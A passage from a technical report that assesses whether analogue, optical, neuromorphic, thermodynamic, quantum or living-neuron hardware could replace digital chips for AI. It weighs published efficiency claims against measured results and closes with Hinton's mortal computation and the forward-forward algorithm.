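Writing weights is slow on IBM's chip, which sets each conductance by trial and error. It sends a pulse, reads the result and adjusts the next pulse, up to 30 times. If every weight took all 30 rounds, rewriting one crossbar would take more than 10 milliseconds, while multiplying by it takes about half a microsecond. This hardly matters for a finished model, which an operator loads once, but training changes the weights at every step. Training also normally calls for much smaller changes than a 4-bit weight allows, since the smallest possible change is about 6% of the weight's range. The cells wear out too.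 Leroux and colleagues think memories of this type are too slow, too power-hungry and too short-lived even to hold the temporary data a model keeps during a conversation.

Researchers therefore usually train the network on digital machines and then load it into the analogue chip, often adding simulated noise during training so that the network learns to tolerate errors. With this method, *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) reports accuracy above 93.5% on CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten categories, a day after programming a network of 361,722 weights. Fischer and colleagues add that a simulation usually needs calibrating to the individual device, which also affects how easily people can copy weights from one analogue chip to another. The newest chips need less tuning, and IBM's chip can run different networks after one initial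 calibration.

An analogue chip that only runs finished networks would still need digital machines to train them. This is a serious limitation for AGI, because the demand for computation is hardest to meet in training.

### Multiplying with light

Light can do the same sums in two main ways.

One optical design uses interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam of light in two, delays one half and recombines them. The delay determines how much the halves reinforce or cancel each other, and so how much light leaves through each of the two exits. One exit gets a share of cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay as an angle and 360° is one full wave. At 60°, that exit gets 75% of the light and the other gets 25%. A mesh of n² interferometers can multiply by any n × n matrix, up to an overall scale, so a 64 × 64 matrix takes about 4,096.

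The other way is to pass light through an array of modulators, each of which lets through an adjustable fraction. Two lamps with brightness 2 and 1 would replace the inputs in the crossbar example. Modulators that pass 30% and 10% of the lamps' light, respectively, give the first detector 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and modulators that pass 20% and 40% give the second 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. These are the crossbar's answers divided by ten.

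Light crosses a centimetre of silicon in less than a fifth of a nanosecond, and the calculation is finished when the light reaches the other side. Several colours can pass through the same array at once, each carrying a different set of inputs. Using light also avoids the energy needed to charge wires.

Besides the problem of conversion, optical chips are hard to make dense. *Photonic advantage of optical encoders* lists large components, poor tolerance of misalignment and limited modulators among the reasons optical neural networks stalled after the 1990s. Components on chips are smaller now but still far larger than transistors. The optical processor that the American company Lightmatter unveiled in 2025 has about one million optical components and 50 billion transistors in the same package. *Analog nanophotonic computing going practical* (Giamougiannis, Tsakyridis and colleagues, 2023)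 still lists small arrays and low precision as the main obstacles to beating digital processors.

The non-linear step between layers is hard to do with light because light beams rarely affect each other, which also makes optical logic difficult. Most designs convert the light to electricity for that step and back to light for the next layer. The optical chip described in MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* does the step on the chip itself.

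Nobody has a practical way to store large numbers of weights as light, so optical chips still load them from electronic memory. Meyer and colleagues' processor handles nine inputs and three outputs at a time and takes 62 milliseconds to load a new set of weights, mostly because of its control electronics. The optical core described in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* updates weights 60 billion times a second and was trained on the device itself to classify small images. But it does only 120 billion operations a second, about 1/37,500 of the rated speed of Nvidia's B200. Optical systems with fixed weights can be much bigger, and *Photonic Matrix Computing* mentions some with millions of artificial neurons, but Meyer and colleagues point out that such designs typically perform one fixed calculation.

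### What real chips have done

IBM's phase-change chip classified 92.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a network of 1.87 million weights, against 93.67% for the same network in software. The largest network that Le Gallo and colleagues tried, an image-captioning network of 4.08 million weights, filled the whole chip and matched the software version. The chip's efficiency is less impressive. It peaks at 9.76 TOPS/W in a fast mode, but all the accuracy tests used a slower, more precise mode that reaches 2.48 TOPS/W. Both figures cover only the matrix multiplications. Including the digital work, one step of the main part of the caption network took 5.24 microjoules, which comes to no more than 1.6 TOPS/W.

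The B200 is rated at 4.5 TOPS/W for 8-bit numbers. The comparison is rough because IBM used an older manufacturing process and digital accelerators rarely reach their rated speed, but it does not show that the analogue chip is more efficient.

Lightmatter's processor ran the most demanding networks of any optical chip. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, by Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, described it in Nature in April 2025. Its tasks included writing Shakespeare-like text and classifying film reviews, according to heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. It ran standard networks without retraining, including BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and its accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains one technique that made this accuracy possible. Most sums fall far below the largest possible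 value, so the chip amplifies the signal before converting it to digital form. This lets a low-precision converter pick up small differences, but it cuts off a few of the largest values.

The processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of laser light, or about 0.82 TOPS/W. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reported that the new optical chips matched electronic ones in raw performance. The comparison is fair for accuracy, but a B200 does 16-bit arithmetic about 35 times as fast and two to three times as efficiently. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature at the same time, describes an optical chip from another company, Lightelligence, whose main selling point, as the title suggests, is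 short delays.

Microsoft's optical computer has the most ambitious efficiency claim. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that sends light from 16 tiny lamps through a modulator array to 16 detectors. Analogue electronics then apply the non-linear step and drive the lamps again, and the loop repeats until the signal settles. The machine converts to digital only at the end, which avoids most of the energy used for conversion. It holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its labels matched those of a digital simulation of the machine on 99.8% of images. But an ordinary computer ran the first and last layers, which together had about 12,700 weights in the 256-weight version.

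Kalinin and colleagues project that a large version would reach 500 TOPS/W, more than 100 times as much as a leading GPU. That is an estimate for a machine nobody has built, and it depends on several improvements:

- Each weight would take one pixel of the modulator. The prototype uses 120.
- The loop would run about 40 times as fast as it does now.
- The networks would be of a special type that repeats the same layer until its output settles. In the tests this took about nine rounds, so a 100-fold gain per operation would become about 11-fold per answer compared with an ordinary network of the same size.

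Kalinin and colleagues hope that networks of this type will reason better than ordinary ones, which might justify the extra rounds. Recognizing handwritten digits is too easy a test to show whether they do.

The results from 2026 are more modest. Meyer and colleagues' processor correctly classified 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72% of 400 images from CIFAR-10, where it also lost more accuracy relative to digital arithmetic. They expect the whole system to draw 2.5 watts, for an efficiency of 0.022 TOPS/W, and attribute most of that power to converters and amplifiers. A larger array should help, because doubling its width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the number of converters. *LightIN* describes a chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with about six bits of precision, at roughly 1.1 TOPS/W.

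| Hardware | Described by | Network | Accuracy | Efficiency in TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip | Le Gallo and colleagues | 1.87 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 92.81% (digital: 93.67%) | 2.48 to 9.76, measured, with converters and stored weights |
| Lightmatter processor | Lightmatter | BERT and others | Close to 32-bit digital | 0.82, company figure for the processor |
| Microsoft optical computer | Kalinin and colleagues | 256 to 4,096 weights in the optical part, simple images | Same labels as its simulation on 99.8% of images | 500, projected for a much larger machine |
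| Heidelberg optical processor | Meyer and colleagues | Small image networks, in pieces | 98.1% on digits, 72% on CIFAR-10 | 0.022, from projected power, with converters |

### The claim of 10,000-fold savings on attention

Some articles claim that analogue chips will cut the energy use of transformers 10,000-fold. The claim goes back to a 2024 paper by Leroux and colleagues, who put the savings at up to 100,000-fold in energy and 100-fold in delay. Ulmann and colleagues put the energy saving at 10,000-fold, but Manea is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation.

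Both figures are for attention, the part of a transformer that compares each new token with earlier ones. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the new query by all the stored keys to get a score for each earlier token, then adds up the stored values in proportion to the scores. A GPU has to move the stored keys and values from memory to the processor for every new token, which takes a lot of energy.

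Ordinary crossbars don't suit a transformer's attention step, because the stored numbers change with every token. Leroux and colleagues instead use "gain cells", which hold each number as charge on a tiny capacitor. The chip can write a cell in 15 nanoseconds, and analogue circuits do both of attention's multiplications without a full conversion to digital in between.

The saving comes with several conditions:

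- The circuits exist only in simulation.
- The language model is GPT-2, from 2019, and it considers only the last 1,024 tokens. Current models handle hundreds of thousands.
- The stored numbers have three bits, the inputs four and the outputs five.
- A simpler function replaces softmax, the usual way of turning scores into proportions. Without correction, the adapted model's predictions were useless. Rescaling and further training brought them back to about GPT-2's level.
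- The saving compares attention alone with attention on consumer graphics cards.

The overall saving depends most on attention's share of the model's energy. If attention used half of the energy, eliminating that use would only halve the total. A tenfold saving would need attention to use at least 90%. The simulated cells also leak, losing 63% of their charge in five milliseconds. If the rest of the model ran on ordinary chips at 100 tokens a second, only 14% would be left when the next token arrived. Leroux and colleagues point to cells made of other materials that hold their charge for seconds, and their chip layout assumes such cells.

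Other papers that count more of the system's energy use report much smaller savings. *X-Former* (2023) reports that its in-memory design uses 3.5 to 7.5 times less energy than an Nvidia GPU, and *Lightening-Transformer* (2023) reports that its optical design uses 6.6 times less than an A100. *Optical Transformers* (2023) estimates that the advantage of optical hardware would keep growing with model size, but also that attention would use a lot of energy for little computation. A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* reports that a crossbar design was as accurate as a GPU on models including GPT-3, again only in simulation.

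A five- to tenfold saving would still be valuable if it carried over to a real product. It would equal one or two years of growth in training compute at the present rate, although these designs are for running models, not training them.

### How small these networks are

DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from 2024, has 671 billion weights, about 160,000 times as many as the largest network on IBM's 64-core chip. In 2023, another IBM team split a larger network, a speech-recognition model with about 45 million weights, across five phase-change chips and got accuracy close to the digital version's. DeepSeek-V3 is still about 15,000 times larger.

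Large models are harder to run on crossbars than on GPUs. A GPU can load the weights of one layer, use them and replace them with the next layer's. Phase-change cells take too long to rewrite for that, so the whole model has to fit on the chips at once. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 160,000 of IBM's 64-core chips, or 23 square metres of silicon. At one byte per weight, it fits in the memory of four B200s. Le Gallo and colleagues say analogue chips need to hold weights much more densely to compete, and suggest stacking layers of memory. Microsoft's team expects its optical machine to hold at most two billion weights, using up to 1,000 modules.

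Lightmatter itself is now concentrating on moving data between chips. Its main product, Passage, carries that data as light, and the company opens its article about the processor by saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. It also concedes that even if arithmetic used almost no energy, moving data would still limit efficiency.

Optical links like these do not change the computing substrate, because digital chips still do the arithmetic and store the weights. If copper wires replaced the optical links, the model would run more slowly and use more electricity, but it would give the same answers.

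## Could brain-like, thermodynamic, quantum or living hardware replace digital chips?

Spiking chips, thermodynamic chips, quantum processors and living neurons differ more from today's machines than analogue and optical chips do, and most of them can't run an unmodified transformer. Building AGI on them would require both the hardware and an algorithm that suits it.

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) point out in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* that engineers designed language models to fit GPUs. If other hardware had been popular, researchers might have found other algorithms, possibly more efficient ones. This is a good reason to explore other combinations of hardware and algorithms, but it isn't evidence that a better one exists.

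### Spiking chips

Most neuromorphic chips communicate by spikes. In a common design, each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its input that slowly leaks away. Suppose the total loses a tenth of its value at each step, an input spike adds 0.4 at each step, and the neuron fires when the total passes 1. The total goes 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, so the neuron fires on the third step and resets to zero. A neuron that receives no spikes needs almost no arithmetic.

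This saves energy when few neurons fire. If 2% of the inputs spike in a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, the layer does two million additions instead of 100 million multiplications, and an addition takes less energy than a multiplication. But a spike is binary, so a spiking network often needs many steps to represent a number precisely. After 50 steps at 2%, the layer has done 100 million additions, which removes most of the saving.

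The best-known spiking chips are digital CMOS. Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, simulates up to a million neurons with digital circuits. SpiNNaker2, from engineers in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small Arm processor cores per chip, similar to those in phones. Both change the architecture but not the device or the signal, so neither is a new substrate by the definition used here. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 would count because it models neurons with analogue voltages, but each chip has only 512 neurons.

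Intel's largest spiking machine, Hala Point (2024), has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, simulates 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is about 11,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses. Intel says the machine reaches 15 TOPS/W on conventional neural networks, about three times the B200's rating, but that figure is for networks with up to 90% of their connections missing.

In the most relevant result for language, Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2 in 2025. The model avoids matrix multiplication by using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. They reported preliminary results in which it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy. Halving a small model's energy use is useful for a battery-powered device, but it is a modest gain for changing both the chip and the algorithm.

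Brain-inspired chips have done better without spikes. In 2024 IBM reported running a language model with three billion weights on 16 of its digital NorthPole chips, which keep all the weights next to the arithmetic. By IBM's own measurements, they used about 1/73 as much energy per token as the fastest-responding GPU in the comparison. The gain came from not having to fetch weights from separate memory, which digital chips can be designed to avoid.

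The main obstacle for spiking chips is the algorithm. The largest spiking language models, the 2025 SpikingBrain family from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have 7 and 76 billion weights, and their developers trained and ran them on GPUs. If spiking turns out to be the right way to build AGI, digital accelerators can already run spiking models, though perhaps less efficiently than spiking chips.

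### Sampling from a Boltzmann distribution

Digital chips use enough energy per switch to overwhelm thermal noise. Thermodynamic computing uses this noise to calculate. Its basic component is often a p-bit, a circuit that flips at random between +1 and −1 with an adjustable probability.

A network of p-bits has an energy, a number that is low when the p-bits agree with the connections between them. At a fixed temperature, physics makes low-energy patterns more common:

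P(x) ∝ e^(−E(x))

This is the Boltzmann distribution, with E measured in units of thermal energy. Take three p-bits in a row. Nodes 1 and 2 prefer to match, and nodes 2 and 3 prefer to differ, so

E = −x₁x₂ + x₂x₃

There are eight possible patterns:

| Patterns of nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Energy | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| + + − and − − + | −2 | 38.8% each |
| + + +, − − −, + − + and − + − | 0 | 5.2% each |
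| + − − and − + + | 2 | 0.7% each |

The chip doesn't calculate these percentages. Each p-bit repeatedly looks at its neighbours and draws a new value at random, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. For node 2 the rule is

P(x₂ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x₁ − x₃)))

If node 1 is + and node 3 is −, node 2 becomes + with 98% probability. If nodes 1 and 3 are equal, their effects on node 2 cancel out and the probability is 50%. After many rounds, the patterns occur in the proportions shown in the table. Nodes 1 and 3 are not directly connected, so they can update at the same time. For the same reason, a large chip can update a large share of its p-bits at once.

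The user queries the network by fixing one node and watching another. With node 1 held at +, node 3 is − about 79% of the time. Measuring this frequency to within one percentage point takes about 1,700 independent samples. Extropic (2025), the best-known company in the field, notes that samples are independent only if the user waits long enough between them.

Training adjusts the connections until the patterns the network produces most often look like the training data. If each p-bit is a pixel, the network then generates pictures. But real data form separate clusters, such as pictures of dogs and pictures of planes, with high-energy nonsense in between. The chance of climbing an energy barrier falls exponentially with its height, from about 1 in 22,000 for a barrier of 10 units to 1 in 485 million for a barrier of 20. A network that fits the data well can therefore keep producing only dogs.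 Jelinčič and colleagues call this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff and blame it for the failure of earlier machines of this kind.

### The simulated 10,000-fold saving

Jelinčič and colleagues, most of whom work at Extropic, avoid the tall barriers by using a chain of two to eight small networks. Each network removes some of the noise from an image, as diffusion models do in ordinary image generators, so none has to jump between distant clusters. The researchers estimate that a chip built this way would match a GPU on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothing, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy per image.

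The researchers have not built the chip. They trained and ran the networks on a GPU that simulated it, and estimated its energy use from a physical model. They built and measured only the random-bit circuit. The probability that it outputs a 1 follows the control voltage along an S-shaped curve, as the rule above requires, and its output becomes nearly independent of its earlier value after about 100 nanoseconds. They also simulated about 200 versions of the circuit for each of three kinds of manufacturing variation.

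The images are also very simple, since every pixel is either black or white. For the slightly harder colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the researchers first needed a conventional neural network to translate the images into binary form. That network was ten times smaller than the purely conventional model they compared it with, and they estimated a total energy saving of roughly tenfold, down from 10,000-fold for the black-and-white images. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, the team acknowledges that simply making the networks larger or more connected eventually makes them less effective.

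### Whitelam's images from noise

Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, proposes a different design, in which each unit holds a continuously varying value such as a voltage. The units move according to the Langevin equation:

dx/dt = −μ ∂V/∂x + √(2μkT) η(t)

The first term pushes a unit towards lower energy V, at a speed set by μ. The second adds random thermal motion, with η as pure noise. The machine computes as its units drift, without a clock or a program.

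Training works in four steps:

1. Show the machine an image of a handwritten digit by biasing 784 visible units, one for each pixel.
2. Switch off the connections and let heat gradually scramble the image, while recording every movement.
3. Calculate how likely a machine with a given set of connections would be to make the same movements in reverse.
4. Adjust the connections to make that more likely, and repeat.

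The trained machine starts from noise and gradually forms an image of a digit. Whitelam also shows that this training finds the connections that reconstruct the image while releasing the least heat.

He ran this in a digital simulation with 512 hidden units and about 532,000 adjustable connections, and trained it on three images, a 0, a 1 and a 2. Some of the 25 outputs he shows are mixtures of digits, and a 1 came out with its colours inverted. Physical Review Letters published the study in January 2026. Nobody has built the computer, so its energy use is unmeasured, but Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* opens by saying that scientists had "built" it, and the headline credits it with using orders of magnitude less energy.

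A follow-up, *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing* (September 2026), is also a simulation with one image each of 0, 1 and 2. It found that low heat alone does not guarantee good images.

### What thermodynamic hardware has done

Normal Computing, a New York company, has built circuits for a simpler task, inverting matrices. Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* compares the parts to springs joined together. A stiff spring jiggles less than a loose one, so the size of its jiggling gives the inverse of its stiffness. In a network of springs, the jiggling gives the inverse of a matrix, which is slow to calculate step by step. The prototype in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) had eight cells. In March 2026, Britain's research agency ARIA presented the company's first chip, CN101, in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic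 computing chip*. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, not inverting them, so a faster inverter would not help them much directly.

The largest working p-bit machine is digital. In *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spread a million p-bits over 18 FPGAs, which are chips whose digital circuits a user can rewire. The machine made a trillion random updates a second, using a digital number generator instead of heat as its source of randomness. They tested it by finding low-energy states of spin glasses, which are models of magnets with conflicting interactions between neighbouring spins. At its normal speed, the machine improved its solutions about as much per round of updates as a GPU that held the whole problem.

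UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* gives scale as the main limitation of earlier machines, none of which had grown beyond a single chip. A smaller version of its machine, with six FPGAs, did 2.5 trillion updates a second on 150 to 180 watts, or about 65 picojoules per update. A supplement to the paper reports a 3.6- to 5.1-fold energy saving over a GPU. The project's leader, Kerem Çamsarı, has a commercial interest in the result because he co-founded a company that sells such hardware.

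### Extropic's Z1 and the claim about transformers

Extropic announced its first large chip, Z1, in the summer of 2026. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, which update more than 50 million times a second on less than one watt. The company has sent the design to the factory and plans early access in 2027. Extropic (2026) says its chips use the heat fluctuations of standard CMOS transistors and that older production lines can make them. Z1 counts as a new substrate in this report because it changes the signal, even though it keeps the device and an ordinary chip factory can make it.

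In September 2026 Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) described a small transformer-like model for the chip and claimed over 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. Each p-bit can take input from only four numbers, because each number needs four p-bits to represent it, so the model leaves out most of a transformer's connections. Averaging many random samples gives the chip's output its precision. The headline figure depends on how busy Nvidia's H100 is:

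| Share of the H100's peak speed in use | H100 energy per token | Extropic's estimate for its own system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 microjoules | 0.29 microjoules | 139 |
| 50% | 8.17 microjoules | 0.29 microjoules | 28 |
| 100% | 4.09 microjoules | 0.29 microjoules | 14 |

These are company estimates, not measurements, and several choices matter:

- **The last step.** The estimates leave out the final calculation that turns the model's output into a choice of word. With it, Extropic's own figure rises to about 136 microjoules. If a GPU needed the same extra energy, the 139-fold saving would shrink to 1.3-fold.
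- **Zeros.** The H100 figure assumes that the GPU multiplies by all the missing connections, which are more than 99% of the total in a layer with 512 inputs. Digital hardware that skipped the zeros would need far less. Extropic's own experiments also suggest that dense models learn more from the same amount of arithmetic.
- **Missing costs.** The estimates exclude moving data between Z1 and the FPGA that works beside it, and don't say how many Z1 chips the model needs.

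Extropic makes one assumption that favours the GPU, which is that an H100 uses 0.177 picojoules per operation, about a quarter of what its rated 16-bit efficiency implies.

The FPGA uses 97% of the energy in the estimate, so Extropic reasonably expects a chip that took over more of the FPGA's work to save much more energy, and suggests a saving of up to 1,000-fold. But GPUs are improving too. If efficiency rose 40% a year, the rate Rahman found, a 2027 GPU would be about five times as efficient as the 2022 H100. At the slower recent rate of 22%, it would be nearly three times as efficient. The 14-fold saving over a fully used H100 would shrink to three- to fivefold against the 2027 GPU.

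The test models are also tiny. Extropic's experiments on how sparse transformers improve with size used at most 10^18 FLOP of training, about 500 million times less than Grok 4. At four connections per weight, it would take about 1.3 million Z1 chips to hold as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 has. Outsiders have not been able to test the Z1, because early access starts in 2027. Extropic has shipped a few dozen small machines with its first test chip to early users. In July it signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, which is a funding plan and not a technical endorsement.

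Extropic's rival Normal Computing raises a more practical objection in *AI inference needs new hardware*, which argues that p-bit chips force users to train new models, while customers want to run the models they already have. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but Z1T supports it, because Extropic had to redesign and retrain the transformer.

Oscillators, which are circuits that swing back and forth, can also compute by physically settling into an answer. When they are connected, each one speeds up or slows down its neighbours until their timing forms a stable pattern, and the differences in timing can represent an image. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, July 2026) describes an image generator of this type. Its engineers say it could use 1,000 times less energy than methods based on Stable Diffusion, a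 popular image generator. That figure is the developers' projection and should carry no more weight than Extropic's.

### Quantum processors

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes. A quantum program changes all the amplitudes at once, but measuring the qubits gives only one random string of n bits, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. The programmer has to arrange the steps so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and people know how to do that for only some problems.

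A few quantum speed-ups are proven. Grover's algorithm (1996) finds one marked item among N with about √N look-ups, so searching a million items takes about 800 instead of half a million on average. Google researchers and academic colleagues proved in 2022 that a quantum computer can learn some properties of quantum systems from exponentially fewer experiments. For factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, quantum algorithms are exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that a faster ordinary method is impossible.

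None of these is the arithmetic of a neural network. Grover's algorithm speeds up many searches, but error correction makes quantum machines slow. If each look-up takes 1,000 steps, and a quantum machine takes 10 microseconds per step while a chip does 10^15 steps a second, the quantum machine is faster only on searches that take more than about three years.

Loading the data is a bigger problem for AI. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough in principle to hold every weight in DeepSeek-V3. But setting a trillion unrelated amplitudes generally takes about a trillion operations, which cancels the speed-up, and each measurement returns only 40 bits. A 2009 algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd solves certain systems of equations exponentially faster if the data are already loaded and the user needs only a summary of the answer. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer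 with comparable access to the data can do nearly as well as a similar quantum algorithm for recommending products.

Quantum networks are also hard to train. Gradient descent uses the gradient to decide which way to adjust each setting, and in 2018 McClean and colleagues proved that for large classes of random quantum circuits the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. With 50 qubits, a typical gradient would be about 3 × 10^-8. Because quantum measurements are random, detecting it would take about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second. Circuits with more structure can avoid this problem, but Cerezo and colleagues have argued that the structure often also lets an ordinary computer simulate them. The usual method of finding the gradient also evaluates the circuit twice for every adjustable setting, whereas a GPU finds the gradient for billions of weights in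 one backward pass.

Quantum error correction has made progress. In 2024 Google showed that spreading one protected "logical" qubit over more physical ones halved its error rate with each step up in size, to about 0.14% per round of correction with 101 physical qubits. In late 2025 Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones, and a Harvard-led team demonstrated the main parts of an error-corrected computer with up to 448 atoms. IBM plans to build a machine by 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can do 100 million operations in a row, which is as many as one B200 chip does in 22 billionths of a second.

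Direct comparisons have not favoured quantum networks either. In 2024 Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, of the quantum-computing company Xanadu, tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Ordinary machine-learning models did better overall without any special tuning. The quantum models often performed as well or better without entanglement, the link between qubits that ordinary machines can't easily copy. The tests used simulated qubits and small problems, so they don't rule out an advantage at larger sizes, but nobody has shown one for large neural networks.

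### Living neurons

Neurons grown in a dish on a grid of electrodes can receive electrical pulses and send out spikes. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Pulses at particular electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse after a hit and random noise after a miss. The team expected the neurons to reorganise to make their input more predictable. Rallies got longer within five minutes, though the cells still missed often.

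The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023 Balcı and colleagues, a group of 30 researchers, objected in the same journal that the data did not support claims of sentience or intelligence. Improvement at Pong does not by itself show either, because it can come from a simple physical memory. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Reading, a slab of electrically responsive gel with no cells in it also got up to 10% better at the game, because charged particles in the gel moved in ways that depended on earlier play.

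Other groups train only the software that reads the cells, a method called reservoir computing. The cells turn an input into a complicated pattern of activity, and a simple program learns to interpret it. In 2023, Cai and colleagues used a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue, as the reservoir in a system to identify which of eight people was speaking. Accuracy rose from 51% to 78% after two days of training. Fischer and colleagues note that researchers have also used a bucket of water as a reservoir, and that a reservoir may have to be much larger than a fully trained network to match its accuracy.

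Since 2025 Cortical Labs has sold a computer called the CL1 for about $35,000. It contains 800,000 human neurons, which live for up to six months, and users can also rent time on one remotely. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to organoids of about 10,000 neurons each, which last around 100 days. Early in 2026 Cortical Labs showed its neurons controlling the shooting game Doom. Ordinary software translated the game into electrical pulses and the neurons' spikes into moves. Some of that software was also trained, so it is hard to say how much the cells contributed.

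At the brain's rate of energy use, 800,000 neurons would need only about 0.16 milliwatts. But a rack of 30 CL1s draws about 850 to 1,000 watts, or roughly 30 watts each, because pumps, heaters and electronics have to keep the cells alive and communicate with them. Scale is a more basic problem, since a culture has about 1/125,000 as many neurons as a brain, and thick tissue dies in the middle without something like blood vessels. The electrodes also reach only a tiny fraction of the cells, and nobody has a training method that sets individual synapses the way gradient descent sets a network's weights. When a culture dies, somebody has to grow and train another one.

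### How the four compare

The last column uses DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights as a reference, although the largest models of 2026 may be bigger.

| Hardware | Largest relevant task shown | Energy | Distance from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic | Language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, in preliminary tests | About half that of a small GPU, as reported by Abreu and colleagues | About 1,800 times fewer weights |
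| Thermodynamic | Spin-glass search with a million p-bits, on digital FPGAs; image generation only in simulation | About 65 picojoules per update, measured on the FPGAs; Extropic's savings are estimates | No language model has run on a thermodynamic chip; even the dense version of Z1T has about 58,000 times fewer weights |
| Quantum | Small classification tasks, mostly in simulation | No measured saving on a neural network | No known way to load or train a network of this size with a speed-up |
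| Living neurons | Simplified Pong; telling eight speakers apart with 78% accuracy | About 30 watts per machine, nearly all for life support and electronics | No language task beyond recognising speakers; 800,000 neurons and a life of months |

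## What is lost when a learned skill cannot be copied from its hardware?

When a culture of neurons dies, whatever it learned is lost. A digital network can still be used after its machine fails, because its weights are numbers that anyone can load onto another machine. In his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a training method, Hinton named these two cases mortal and immortal computation. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his description of mortal weights as "only useful for that specific hardware instance".

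Mortal computation can happen in ordinary electronics too. Suppose a task needs two resistors on an analogue chip to conduct 10 units between them. The first has a fault, so it conducts 8 when set to 5. Training on that chip will set the second to 2 to reach the right total. If an engineer copies the settings 5 and 2 to a chip without the fault, the resistors will conduct 7 units instead of the 10 the task needs.

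Hinton thought low power might make it worth accepting that a learned skill cannot be copied from its hardware. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), he wrote that this approach, called mortal computation, "may be the only option" for running a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. This is a claim about energy use, since it depends on the power budget. Mortal computation would also need a training method that works without a model of the hardware.

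### Why backpropagation needs a model of the hardware

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the output. Take a chain of two weights, where the first unit computes h = f(w₁x) and the output is y = w₂h. The effect of w₁ on the error E is

dE/dw₁ = (dE/dy) × w₂ × f′(w₁x) × x

An engineer can measure the input x and the output error, but calculating the update also requires the true values of the weight w₂ and the slope f′, which are properties of the circuit. If the engineer set w₂ to 0.02 and the device ended up at −0.03, the calculated update has the wrong sign and makes the error bigger. One weight that close to zero hardly matters, but a deep network multiplies many such factors together. Running the backward pass in analogue circuits doesn't solve the problem. Ulmann and colleagues note that it usually needs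 dedicated circuitry and that mismatched devices cause errors in the gradient.

Engineers can instead build a software model of the device, a "digital twin", and run backpropagation through it. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) notes that the model takes many measurements to build, that every device needs its own, and that engineers have to retrain it as the hardware drifts.

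### How the forward-forward algorithm works

Hinton replaced the backward pass with a second forward pass and gave every layer its own objective. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the formulas. A layer's "goodness" is the sum of the squares of its units' outputs:

G = Σ y_j²

The layer turns its goodness into a probability that the input is genuine, using a threshold θ:

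P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G − θ)))

Training on labelled images then goes like this:

1. In the positive pass, the network receives an image together with its correct label, such as a handwritten 7 marked "7".
2. In the negative pass, it receives an image with a wrong label, such as the same 7 marked "3".
3. Each layer changes its own weights to raise its goodness on the positive input and lower it on the negative one.
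4. Each layer rescales its outputs to a fixed total length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could tell the two inputs apart from the length alone and would learn nothing new.

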